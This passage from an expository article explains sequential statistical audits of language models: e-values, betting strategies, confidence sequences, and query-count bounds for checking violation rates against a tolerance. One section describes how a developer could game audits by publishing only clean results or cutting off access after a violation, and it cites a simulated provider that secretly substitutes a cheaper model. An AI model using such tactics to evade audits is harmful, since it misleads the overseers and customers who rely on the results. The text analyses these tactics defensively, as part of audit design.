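The bet on 2% can only show that the model passes a rule. If the first two responses are violations, the e-value falls to 0.04. The bet has then gone badly, but that doesn't establish that the model violates the rule. A low e-value can still be a reason to stop. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) tested language models on yes-or-no judgments in batches of 20 trials. The hypothesis was that a model was right half the time. Ekekezie rejected it if the e-value reached 20 and classed the test as futile if the e-value fell to 0.05.

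To fail a rule, the auditor needs a second e-process, which tests the hypothesis that the violation rate is 10% or lower. Suppose the auditor bets on 20%. A violation then doubles the evidence, and a clean response multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or 0.889. The average factor is 0.889 + 1.111p, which is at most 1 for every rate within the tolerance. The auditor updates both e-processes with each label and stops when either reaches 20:

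| Violations so far | "Met" if the count is still this low at query | "Violated" if the count gets this high by query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | – |
| 1 | 56 | – |
| 2 | 75 | – |
| 3 | 95 | – |
| 4 | 115 | – |
| 5 | 135 | 8 |
| 6 | 155 | 15 |
| 7 | – | 22 |

For each violation, the auditor needs about 19 additional clean responses to reach a "met" verdict. A rule with seven or more violations can still pass, but only after more than 155 queries.

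Neither test needs the stricter threshold that usually compensates for two chances of error, because only one of the two verdicts can be false. The violation rate is either within the tolerance or above it. If it is within the tolerance, the only possible error is a "violated" verdict, and if it is above, the only possible error is a "met" verdict. Either error has a probability of at most 5%. The two e-processes also can't both be above 1 at the same time, because every response reduces their product.

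Both limits apply right up to the tolerance, whereas the SPRT for 5% against 15% gave no such protection between those two rates. The drawback is that, with these bets, a model with a violation rate between about 5% and 14.5% may never get a verdict, no matter how many queries the auditor sends. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports a similar problem in testing whether classifiers treat two groups alike within a tolerance. Audits of models close to the tolerance were often inconclusive within realistic budgets.

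The auditor can also run the same kind of test for every possible violation rate, not just 10%, and keep the rates the data have not ruled out. These rates form an interval for the true rate, and the interval remains valid while queries are still arriving.

### How to choose the bets

The error guarantee holds whichever rate the auditor bets on, but the choice greatly affects how long an audit takes. The table compares three bets for passing a rule. The averages assume the auditor continues until the evidence reaches 20.

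| Bet on a rate of | Factor for a clean response | Factor for a violation | Clean responses in a row for "met" | Average queries if the true rate is 2% | Average queries if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.111 | 0 | 29 | No verdict in 44% of audits | No verdict in 77% of audits |
| 2% | 1.089 | 0.2 | 36 | About 60 | About 7,000 |
| 5% | 1.056 | 0.5 | 56 | About 77 | About 180 |

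Betting everything on a zero violation rate reproduces the earlier fixed test, in which 29 clean responses are enough to pass the rule. It is the fastest bet if the model never breaks the rule. But a single violation multiplies the evidence by zero, and no number of clean responses can raise it again. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against any strategy that risks losing all the evidence.

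An auditor who chose the bet with the highest average evidence would make this mistake. For every true rate below 10%, the bet on zero has the highest average, because a few very large wins outweigh the many audits that end with nothing. The usual aim is therefore to maximise the average logarithm of the evidence. As in the SPRT, logarithms add up from one response to the next, so the average gain per response determines how fast the evidence grows over a long audit. The criterion comes from gambling and finance, where John Kelly popularised it in 1956. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen call it growth-rate optimality when it is applied to tests.

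By this criterion, the best bet is on the true violation rate. At a true rate of 2%, a bet on 2% increases the logarithm by an average of 0.051 per query, compared with 0.039 for a bet on 5%. At a true rate of 5%, the bet on 2% gains only 0.0004, which is why the audit takes so long. The auditor doesn't know the true rate, but there are two common ways to deal with this.

One way is to divide the starting money among several bets, called a mixture. An auditor who puts half on a 2% violation rate and half on 5% needs 41 clean responses in a row to pass a rule. The total is always at least half of what the 5% bet alone would have produced, so if the true rate is 5%, the auditor needs on average at most about 40 more queries than someone who bet only on 5%. Spreading the money evenly over all rates from 0% to 10% raises the requirement to 43 clean responses in a row, or 66 queries if one is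 a violation.

The other way, called the plug-in method, is to estimate the violation rate from the labels so far and bet on that estimate. The raw share of violations is a poor estimate because it is zero until the first violation, which would lead the auditor to bet everything. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing it slightly. For example, the auditor can add half a violation to the count, divide by the number of responses plus one, and skip the bet whenever the result is 10% or higher. If there are no violations, the auditor can then pass the model after 44 responses. Ramdas and Wang prove that, under suitable conditions, the e-value from plug-in bets eventually grows as fast as it would if the auditor had known the true rate from the start.

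Both methods adapt to the data, but the auditor must fix each bet before seeing the response it applies to. Pitsiorlas and colleagues instead use the generalised likelihood ratio. After each response, it compares how well all the labels so far fit the best-fitting rate within the tolerance and the best-fitting rate outside it. This amounts to choosing the bets after seeing the results, and the researchers say that their stopping thresholds do not give exact guarantees.

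In the running example, with a threshold of 20, their statistic would pass a rule after 29 clean responses, 56 responses with one violation, or 74 with two. A model whose violation rate equals the tolerance would have a 6.2% chance of passing by the 74th query, and that chance would keep rising with further queries. The excess over 5% is small at first, but an auditor who promises a 5% limit would have to raise the threshold to use this method.

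Past labels can also guide the choice of prompts. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves that the evidence remains valid when a tester uses earlier results to choose the next source of data, if the hypothesis covers every source. An auditor searching for violations can therefore concentrate on the kinds of prompt that have produced them. Evidence of 20 then shows that the violation rate exceeds 10% on at least one kind. This doesn't work for showing that a model passes a rule, because evidence against the hypothesis that the rate is above 10% on every kind of prompt shows only that at least one kind has a rate of 10% or less.

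### An early application to audits

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses these methods to test whether a model gives two groups the same average output. The auditor receives predictions in pairs, one from each group, and multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ × (first prediction − second prediction) after each pair, where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If the group averages are equal, this factor averages 1 for any λ chosen before the pair arrives. An online learning algorithm uses the earlier predictions to set λ between −0.5 and 0.5, so the auditor increasingly bets on the group that has received higher outputs.

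The researchers ran simulated audits on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They trained models that treated the groups unequally, with a gap of about 3 percentage points in the credit data and 6 points in the insurance data. They compared betting with two ways of repeating a fixed-size permutation test on successive batches of data.

Repeating the test at the same level after every batch produced far too many false findings. It was faster than betting in a few cases, but only with a very high false-positive rate. Halving the error level with each new batch controlled the errors, but the auditor took longer to detect unfair models. Betting stayed within the chosen error level and almost always found unfairness fastest for a given false-positive rate. Chugg and colleagues did not compare betting with other sequential tests, so these results support it over repeated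 fixed-size tests but not over the SPRT.

Chugg and colleagues also address audits that run out of money. When that happens, the auditor can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and reject the hypothesis if the evidence is at least that number divided by α. In the running example, an auditor stuck at 12.9 would reject the hypothesis with a probability of 64%. The overall error limit remains 5%, but the auditor can do this only once, and Chugg and colleagues advise against it if more data may arrive. A public verdict on a model would also be hard to defend if it depended on a random draw.

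Chugg and colleagues' main test can show that a model is unfair but can never certify it as fair, because the hypothesis is exact equality between the groups. They also describe a version with a tolerance, in which the auditor separately tests whether the first group's average is too far above the second's and whether it is too far below. If the model is fair, a mistake in either test leads to a false finding of unfairness. They correct for this by raising the threshold from 1/α to 2/α, or from 20 to 40 at the 5% level. An auditor testing whether a rule is met or violated does not need this correction, because only one of those verdicts can be wrong.

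### Continuing an earlier audit

Suppose a second auditor gains access to the model that the first had to abandon when the evidence stood at 12.9. The second auditor can start from 12.9 instead of 1, and six more clean responses bring the evidence to 21.4, enough for a "met" verdict. If the model violates the rule, the new responses multiply the evidence by at most 1 on average, whatever the first auditor found, so the 5% limit still holds. The second auditor can therefore continue because the first result looked promising, and can also choose a different bet.

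Ramdas and Wang call this optional continuation and explain why p-values don't allow it. An auditor who runs a fixed test at the 5% level and narrowly misses significance has already used up the permitted chance of error. Standard methods for combining p-values don't help, because they assume a set number of independent studies, and here the auditor runs the second study only because the first looked promising.

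Readers can also apply different standards to the same evidence. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, several countries run successive trials of a vaccine and multiply their e-values. Wealthier countries start vaccinating when the product reaches 20, while others wait for 100. Similarly, a customer might accept a model at 20 while a regulator waits for a higher value. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) extends the approach to audits of many data streams at once, which test whether a system works as intended on all of them.

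The e-values from two audits can be multiplied only if the second audit uses new responses. Two auditors who analyse the same 30 responses and each obtain an e-value of 12.9 can't multiply their results, but they can average them if they chose the weights in advance. Both audits must also test the same rule with the same tolerance.

An auditor who bets recklessly can also wipe out the earlier evidence. If the second auditor bets everything on a zero violation rate and then sees a violation, the combined e-value falls from 12.9 to zero and stays there. Ramdas and Wang suggest that the parties agree beforehand to average each new e-value with 1 before multiplying. The second auditor could then lose at most half of the earlier evidence, leaving about 6.4.

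Selective reporting is a greater danger. Suppose a model breaks a rule slightly more than 10% of the time, and its developer commissions separate audits of 20 queries each. About one audit in eight will find no violations, and each of these clean audits gives an e-value of 5.5. If the developer publishes only the clean audits, the e-values from two of them multiply to 30, and the model appears to meet the rule. Getting two clean audits would take about 16 audits on average. The product of the e-values from all the audits would almost certainly be far below 1.

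A developer could do something similar by watching its own logs and cutting off access after a violation, before the auditor receives the response. For a model at the tolerance, the reported evidence would then average 5 instead of 1, and about four such audits would typically reach 20. An auditor who wants to pass a model on a rule can guard against this by counting every unanswered query as a violation. Selective publication is harder to detect from outside, but if auditors registered each audit before the first query, readers could check whether any results were missing.

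## How can the violation rate be reported while queries are still arriving?

An auditor can report the violation rate with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each query. With a stated probability, here 95%, every interval in the series contains the true rate. The auditor can therefore publish the latest interval at any time, and can stop once the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerance. In the running example, 60 clean responses in a row give an upper limit of 11.2% or 7.1%, depending on a choice the auditor makes before the first query.

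### Why a verdict and a raw percentage are not enough

A "met" verdict at a 10% tolerance covers both a model that breaks the rule once in a thousand responses and one that breaks it once in eleven. A customer who can accept only 3% learns little from that verdict, but can compare an interval for the violation rate with any tolerance. An interval also makes an undecided result more useful, because it shows whether the audit has narrowed the rate to between 6% and 13%, for example, or only to between 0% and 60%.

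The auditor can report the share of responses that broke the rule, which is correct on average if the number of queries is fixed in advance. But if the auditor uses the results to decide when to stop, this share is usually biased, because the auditor tends to stop when it is unusually low or high.

With the earlier pair of bets on violation rates of 2% and 20%, a rule can pass after 36 responses with no violations, 56 with one or 75 with two. The observed violation rate at a "met" verdict is therefore 0%, 1.8%, 2.7% and so on, and never exceeds about 5%. If the true rate is 2%, the auditor will report 1.3% on average, which is about a third too low.

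The bias is upward instead when an auditor tests until the first violation and then estimates the rate as one divided by the number of queries. For a model with a violation rate of 10%, the estimate averages 26%, because a violation on the first query gives an estimate of 100% and a first violation on the second query gives 50%.

An estimate adjusted for how the auditor picks prompts can still be biased if the decision to stop depends on the results. *CELEUS* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating language models with fewer labels, gives a weighted estimate that is sure to be unbiased only when the number of labels is fixed in advance. The method therefore relies on an interval for its guarantee. An auditor can still publish the raw share of violations, but should report the interval next to it.

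### How a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary interval

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true violation rate in at least 95% of audits of a given size. But the audits that miss the true rate at 50 queries need not be the ones that miss it at 51, so the share of audits with at least one wrong interval grows as the auditor keeps looking. With a confidence sequence, at least 95% of audits never produce a wrong interval. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the key difference as the position of "for all sample sizes", which belongs inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence and outside it for an ordinary interval.

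Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at every stopping time, and even at times chosen in hindsight. A developer could search the finished record for the most flattering interval, and it would still contain the true rate with at least 95% probability.

*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) simulates an audit of a provider that secretly answers some queries with a cheaper model. It mixes real replies from a large and a small Qwen model in known proportions, producing 200 streams of 300 replies for each of two prompts, and estimates the small model's share after every reply. The allowed error rate is 10%. When the true share is 10%, an interval designed for a fixed sample size exceeds that error rate under constant monitoring, while the paper's confidence sequences stay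 below it.

Howard and colleagues trace the idea to at least a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins. In the 1980s, Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull developed a version called repeated confidence intervals, mainly for studies with a limited number of looks at the data. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the subject remained a niche until around 2017, when interest grew rapidly. One reason was the spread of online experiments, in which companies watch results continuously, often with no planned end date.

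Many of the newer methods make very few assumptions about the data, which can make them imprecise for an audit. Howard and colleagues give a simple formula for an interval whose width depends only on the number of observations. For yes-or-no labels, the interval is about ±26 percentage points after 60 queries, even if all 60 responses are clean. They advise against using the formula unless simplicity is vital. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives an interval that adapts to how much the data vary and is centred on the raw average.

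*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) obtains narrower intervals by betting against every possible average. The method works for any measurement with known limits. For the 1-to-7 grades in OpenAI's suite, for example, it gives an interval for the average grade. For yes-or-no labels, the bets reduce to likelihood ratios, and the auditor can calculate the interval exactly.

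### Testing every possible rate at once

To build the sequence, the auditor tests each candidate rate between 0% and 100% with its own e-process, which measures the evidence against that rate. After each query, the interval contains every rate whose e-process is still below 1/α, which is 20 here.

These tests need no correction for multiple testing, because only one candidate is the true rate. The interval is wrong only if the evidence against that candidate ever reaches 20, which by Ville's inequality happens in at most 5% of audits. Keeping false candidates widens the interval but doesn't make it wrong.

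The auditor can also make each exclusion permanent, keeping a rate out of the interval even if its evidence later falls below 20. This doesn't change the guarantee, because the original proof already covers every query. Occasionally, every candidate rate will be excluded. Then either the audit is one of the 5% in which the true rate is wrongly excluded, or an assumption is false, for example because the violation rate changed during the audit.

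A single fixed bet produces a poor confidence sequence. Howard and colleagues point out that an interval built from an SPRT does not shrink to a single value as data accumulate, because the SPRT tests against only one alternative. The usual remedy is to divide the stake among many bets.

### The beta-binomial formula

For an audit with yes-or-no labels, the auditor can spread the money according to a beta distribution, a family of curves over the rates from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters, a and b. After n queries with s violations, the evidence against a candidate rate p is

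E(p) = B(a + s, b + n − s) / [B(a, b) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ].

B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(x, y) = (x − 1)! (y − 1)! / (x + y − 1)!. The numerator divided by B(a, b) is the average probability of the observed labels over all the bets. The remaining terms are the probability of those labels if the true rate is p.

The same formula has a Bayesian interpretation. If the beta distribution is a prior, E(p) is the prior density at p divided by the posterior density at p. The auditor excludes a rate once its posterior density is at most a twentieth of its prior density. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses this interpretation to construct confidence sequences.

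Suppose all 60 responses are clean and the auditor used the flat prior, Beta(1,1), which treats all rates alike. The average probability of 60 clean responses is then 1/61, so

E(p) = 1 / [61 × (1 − p)⁶⁰].

This is below 20 when (1 − p)⁶⁰ is greater than 1/1,220, which means p is below 11.2%. The interval runs from 0% to 11.2%, and the auditor cannot yet pass the rule.

An auditor who expects few violations might instead choose Beta(1,19), which has a mean of 5% and puts 86% of its probability on rates below 10%. The average probability of 60 clean responses then rises from 1/61 to 19/79, and the upper limit falls to 7.1%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary exact interval with a fixed sample of 60.

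| Clean responses, no violations | Upper limit with Beta(1,1) | Upper limit with Beta(1,19) | Ordinary exact interval, fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.1% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| 40 | 15.4% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 60 | 11.2% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The gap between the last column and the others comes from allowing the audit to stop at any time. Howard and colleagues found that a well-tuned confidence sequence can stay within twice the width of an ordinary interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000. In the last row of the table, the flat prior gives slightly more than twice the ordinary width because it puts so little weight on very low rates.

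### What the prior changes

The prior affects the width of the interval but not its validity. The evidence against the true rate is a likelihood ratio that averages 1 for any prior the auditor fixes before seeing labels, so the 5% limit holds even if the prior is badly wrong.

A bad prior widens the interval less than one might expect. If 18 of 60 responses break the rule, the flat prior gives an interval from 14% to 50%. Beta(1,19), under which a rate of 30% is very unlikely, gives 11% to 55%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a flat prior for anyone with no idea of the true value, but note that a riskier choice does fairly little harm.

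That advice suits someone who only wants an estimate, but an auditor who also wants a quick verdict has to consider how the prior affects the stopping point. The auditor declares the rule met when the whole interval is below 10%, declares it violated when the whole interval is above 10%, and otherwise continues or reports "undecided". A verdict can be false only if the interval misses the true rate, so the probability of a false verdict is at most 5%.

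| Prior | Upper limit after 60 clean responses | Clean responses in a row for "met" | Violations in a row for "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 11.2% | 69 | 2 |
| Beta(1,19) | 7.1% | 40 | 8 |
| Half of each | 8.1% | 47 | 3 |

With the flat prior, the audit fails a bad model very quickly but is slow to pass a good one, because nine tenths of the prior's weight is on rates above the tolerance. Beta(1,19) has the opposite problem, so the audit is slow to fail a bad model. An equal mixture of the two priors avoids most of both delays and seems the best default of the three.

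With all three priors, the interval eventually narrows to the true rate, so an auditor who continues long enough will reach a verdict on any model whose rate isn't exactly 10%. The pair of bets on 2% and 20% doesn't guarantee this. With the flat prior, the auditor still needs roughly 400 queries before the upper limit drops below 10% for a model that breaks the rule in 5% of its responses.

### Audits with a fixed set of prompts

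So far each prompt has been a fresh draw from a large population. Many audits instead use a fixed set, such as SpecEval's 20 prompts per statement. An auditor with such a set can ask how many of these 20 responses break the rule, or how often the model breaks the rule on all the prompts the set is meant to represent.

The first question is easier because each label leaves fewer unknowns. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate this with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 random draws without replacement, they could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green. After all 1,000 draws, the confidence interval shrinks to the exact number of green balls.

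In a set of 20 prompts, a violation share above 10% means at least three violations. Suppose the auditor labels the responses in random order and starts by treating every total from 0 to 20 violations as equally likely. After 16 clean responses, the evidence against a total of three is 16.8. After 17, it is 63, and the evidence against higher totals is greater, so the auditor can stop and state that the share in this set is at most 10%. This result applies only to the set, because even 20 clean responses would be too few to show that the violation rate on other prompts is below 10%.

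The method in *CELEUS* addresses both questions. It was designed for large benchmarks on which the model has already answered every question but each label is expensive. Before any labelling, the evaluator gives every answer a surrogate score, a cheap guess at whether it is wrong. The method then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an unlabelled answer at random, with a higher probability for answers whose surrogate score is likely to be far off.
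2. It estimates the error rate for the whole set from the labels already collected and the surrogate scores for everything else.
3. It corrects this estimate by the difference between the new label and its surrogate score, divided by the size of the set times the probability of picking that answer. Dividing by the probability compensates for picking some answers more often than others, so the estimate remains unbiased at each step.
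4. It uses the corrected estimate to update the bets against every candidate error rate for the set, and keeps the candidates whose evidence is below the threshold.

The resulting interval is for the fixed set. To extend it to the wider population, the method adds a margin at both ends based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For yes-or-no labels and a set of N prompts, the margin is

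√(ln(2/α₂) / 2N),

where α₂ is the share of the error level set aside for this step. The experiments split the 5% equally, with 2.5% for the bets and 2.5% for the margin.

The researchers tested the method on benchmarks for sentiment classification, news topics and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, each with between 68,221 and 127,600 questions. They used six pairs of a large model under test and a smaller helper model, ran each pair 50 times, and stopped each run when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. The baseline was a standard betting method that picked questions uniformly and used no surrogate scores.

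| Benchmark | Baseline, median labels | Without surrogate scores or guided choice | Full method | Saving over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| News topics (AG News) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

The simpler version in the middle column, with uniform sampling and no surrogate scores, achieved most of the 54–62% saving. Non-uniform sampling and surrogate scores account for only about a fifth to two fifths of it.

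Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups similar questions and adjusts the groups as labels arrive. In the researchers' synthetic test with a 5% error level, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the new method. Cer-Eval's theory assumes fixed groups, so does not cover groups that depend on the labels.

These savings will not carry over directly to most compliance audits. The method saves labels but not model responses, because it needs an answer to every question in the set. The surrogate scores in the main experiments also relied on the probabilities the tested model assigned to each possible answer. An outside auditor often cannot see these probabilities, and free-form text has no simple equivalent.

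The margin for the wider population is a greater obstacle. With more than 68,000 questions, it is under 0.6 percentage points either way. With 596 prompts, the size of OpenAI's suite, it is 6.1 points, and with SpecEval's 20 prompts per statement it is 33.1 points. An auditor who labeled all 20 responses and found no violations would still have to report an upper limit of 33%. To reach the 5-point width used in the experiments, a set generally needs at least about 3,500 prompts. If the model almost never breaks the rule, the interval stops at 0% and only the upper margin counts, but the set still needs nearly 900 prompts.

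Much of this margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a violation rate near 50%, where results vary most. With the same 2.5% error share, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 20% for 20 clean prompts and 0.7% for 596. If the prompts are independent random draws from the population, the auditor can avoid the margin by labelling them in random order and using the beta-binomial formula, which applies directly to the population rate. If someone hand-picked the prompts, as in SpecEval, neither calculation supports a claim about ordinary use.

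### Whether to choose the prompts adaptively

Picking the most informative prompts can backfire. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) studied how to estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions when earlier models' results are available. They used those results to predict which questions the new model would answer correctly, and compared several adaptive ways of choosing the next question with uniform random sampling. They counted how many questions each method needed to reach a given interval width.

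No method was best on all the synthetic datasets. With intervals built by betting, uniform sampling was competitive on all of them and sometimes beat the adaptive methods. In one experiment, the researchers gave the adaptive method the true probability of a correct answer for every question, but with betting intervals it still did much worse than uniform sampling.

The correction for unequal sampling causes this. If a question has a very small chance of selection, dividing by that chance produces a huge correction when the question is selected. The auditor's money must never become negative, even then, so all the bets have to be small and the evidence grows slowly. Poor predictions cause a further loss, especially when the new model differs from the earlier ones.

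Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary, and their results don't contradict those of *CELEUS*, which guarantees every remaining question at least 40% of its chance under uniform sampling. But the guided choice in *CELEUS* reduced the variance of the estimates by only 5% on the news benchmark, compared with 27% on sentiment and 20% on MMLU. For an audit with a few dozen prompts per rule and no reliable predictions, a random order is safer within each rule. The auditor still has to decide how to divide queries between rules.

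## How many queries does early stopping save?

At a 10% tolerance, an auditor needs about 30 queries to pass a model that never breaks a rule, and about 20 to fail one that breaks it 30% of the time. If the true violation rate is 8% or 12%, the auditor needs well over 1,000 queries, and no choice of test changes that number much. For a model with a 2% violation rate, stopping early saves about a third of the queries that a fixed-size test would use.

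### A rule of thumb

Evidence grows fastest when the auditor bets on the true violation rate. Suppose that rate is p and the tolerance is q. A violation multiplies the evidence by p/q, and a clean response multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The logarithm of the evidence therefore changes by an average per query of

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The auditor can give a verdict once the logarithm of the evidence reaches ln(1/α), so the audit takes about

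ln(1/α) / kl(p, q)

queries. At the 5% level, the numerator is almost exactly 3. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, call this relation the fundamental design equation for trials that use e-values.

| True violation rate | Average gain per query | Average queries needed | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.105 | 28.4 | Met |
| 2% | 0.051 | 58.4 | Met |
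| 5% | 0.017 | 179 | Met |
| 8% | 0.0024 | 1,260 | Met |
| 9% | 0.0006 | 5,230 | Met |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 1,420 | Violated |
| 15% | 0.012 | 245 | Violated |
| 20% | 0.044 | 67.5 | Violated |
| 30% | 0.154 | 19.5 | Violated |

Real tests take slightly longer, because the evidence usually overshoots the threshold. The bets on 2% and 5% in the earlier examples took about 60 and 180 queries when they matched the true rate.

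### Why no test can do much better

Cortinovis and colleagues note that no other way of betting makes the logarithm of the evidence grow faster on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove a stronger result, which covers tests of every kind, in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*. If a test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, however long it runs, and is sure to reject a false one eventually, its average length is at least the rule of thumb's figure.

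This proof covers yes-or-no labels. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio of the true rate p to the tolerance q when the test stops. The probability that a model exactly at the tolerance passes equals the average of 1/Λ, taken at the true rate. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least exp(−average of ln Λ). To keep the probability at or below 5%, the average of ln Λ must therefore be at least ln 20. Each query adds kl(p, q) to that average, so the test needs at least ln 20 / kl(p, q) queries on average.

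If an auditor allows 5% of audits of a compliant model to end without a verdict, the minimum number of queries falls by about 12%.

### Borderline rules and strict tolerances

When the true violation rate is close to the tolerance, the divergence shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of queries. A rule that the model breaks 8% of the time needs 21 times as many queries as one it breaks 2% of the time. If the true rate is exactly at the 10% tolerance, the divergence is zero and no amount of data will reliably lead to a decision. An auditor with a few hundred queries per rule should expect some rules to stay undecided.

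Very strict tolerances require many queries even if the model is perfect. At a tolerance of 0.1%, passing a model that never breaks the rule still takes nearly 3,000 clean responses, as many as a fixed-size test, so stopping early saves nothing. Passing a model that breaks the rule once in 2,000 responses, half the tolerated rate, takes about 19,500 queries. Failing a bad model takes far fewer, about 213 if it breaks the rule 1% of the time, ten times the tolerated rate.

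A stricter error level adds comparatively few queries, because the number of queries depends on the logarithm of the error level. Lowering the error level from 5% to 1% takes 54% more queries.

### What unlimited looks cost

The rule of thumb assumes that the auditor knows which rate to bet on. Otherwise, the auditor has to spread the money across several rates or learn the rate from the labels, and in both cases evidence accumulates more slowly. In the betting test that Bharti and colleagues use for each data stream, the average number of observations grows at most in proportion to (1/Δ²) ln(1/(αΔ²)), where Δ is the distance between the true average and the tested one. The Δ² inside the logarithm makes the test slower than the ideal when Δ is small. With the flat prior from the previous section, a model with an 8% violation rate needs roughly 3,100 queries to pass, compared with 1,260 if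 the auditor bets on 8% from the start.

Part of this extra width is unavoidable if the auditor wants to be free to keep looking forever. After n queries, the observed share of violations typically differs from the true rate p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). But over an endless audit, the largest deviations grow to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, by the law of the iterated logarithm. An interval that must hold at every look therefore has to shrink more slowly than an ordinary 95% interval, which always extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

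The iterated logarithm grows very slowly, from 2.1 standard errors at 10,000 queries to 2.3 at a million. In practice, most of the confidence sequence's extra width comes from keeping the total error at 5% from the first query onwards. If 10% of 1,000 responses break a rule, an ordinary interval extends about 1.9 percentage points either way, and the flat-prior confidence sequence about 3.5 points. The auditor needs about 3,900 queries to narrow the confidence sequence to 1.9 points.

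Agrawal and colleagues show that tests similarly need extra queries when the true rate is near the tolerance. For any test that is sure to reject a false hypothesis eventually, there are rates arbitrarily close to the tolerance at which the average number of queries grows at least like (1/kl) × ln ln(1/kl). The extra factor, ln ln(1/kl), is small, but it can't be removed by choosing different bets.

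### Designs with planned looks

An auditor who can schedule the looks in advance can avoid some of this loss with a group-sequential design, which divides the permitted error among a few planned looks. Pocock's version uses the same p-value threshold at each look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start very strict and loosen at later looks. For five looks and a 5% error level, their thresholds are roughly 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.84%, 2.3% and 4.1%. The last threshold is close to 5%, so a study that runs to the end loses little from the earlier looks.

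In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the timing of looks at the data more flexible. Their method fixes how much of the permitted error investigators can use by the time each fraction of the data has arrived. Investigators can then move or add looks, as long as they know the planned total amount of data and don't use the results to decide when to look.

In medicine, about 61% of published group-sequential trials use O'Brien–Fleming-type limits, according to *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026). These limits require a smaller increase in sample size than Pocock's (*Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, 2025). But an auditor who wants to use few queries on average has different priorities from a doctor who wants a reliable final analysis. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer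 Linear Programming* (2026) computes the designs that need the fewest observations on average to reject. In every setting examined, these designs use up the permitted error even faster than Pocock's.

In the running example, suppose an auditor plans four looks and passes the rule after 36 queries if there are no violations, after 56 if there is at most one, after 75 if there are at most two, or after 102 if there are at most four. A model whose true violation rate equals the tolerance has an exact 4.9% chance of passing. The table compares this design with a fixed-size test and with the e-process that bets on a 2% violation rate, for a model whose true rate is 2%.

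| Test | Most queries | Average queries | Models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, at most four violations | 89 | 89 | 97% |
| Four planned looks | 102 | 56 | 96% |
| E-process, cut off at 102 queries | 102 | 55 | 91% |
| E-process, no cut-off | No limit | About 60 | 100% |

The planned design and the e-process have the same first three stopping points. The planned design then does better because its last look is at the 102nd query, where the auditor can use all the remaining permitted error. The e-process reserves some of that error for later queries that the auditor will never make. The planned design's average of 56 queries is close to the minimum of about 53 for any test with the same error rate and the same chance of passing this model.

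Sokolova and Sokolov find a larger gap in detection rates in simulated drug trials with up to 200 patients per arm, 20 looks and a 2.5% error level. The response rate was 45% with the drug and 30% in the control group. An O'Brien–Fleming-type design detected this difference in 86% of trials and an e-process in 72%, with almost the same average number of patients. Across other settings, the gap ranged from about 2 to 28 percentage points and was widest for small effects.

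They also report that the ranking reverses when investigators look at the data after every pair of patients, with the group-sequential design falling to 10% and the e-process rising to 75%. That result is doubtful. The group-sequential design's error rate in that simulation was 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%, which suggests that the calibration failed. In theory, going from 20 looks to continuous monitoring raises the final O'Brien–Fleming limit only from about 2.14 to 2.24 standard errors, which is far too little to explain the drop.

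Sequential tests save more observations when the true effect is larger than the planner assumed. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed design always takes 2,676 observations, while the anytime-valid test takes fewer on average and far fewer when the planner has underestimated the effect. According to *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022), an investigator must plan for a larger maximum sample with an anytime-valid test than with a fixed-size test, but the average sample is no larger and sometimes smaller.

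### Whether anytime validity can be free

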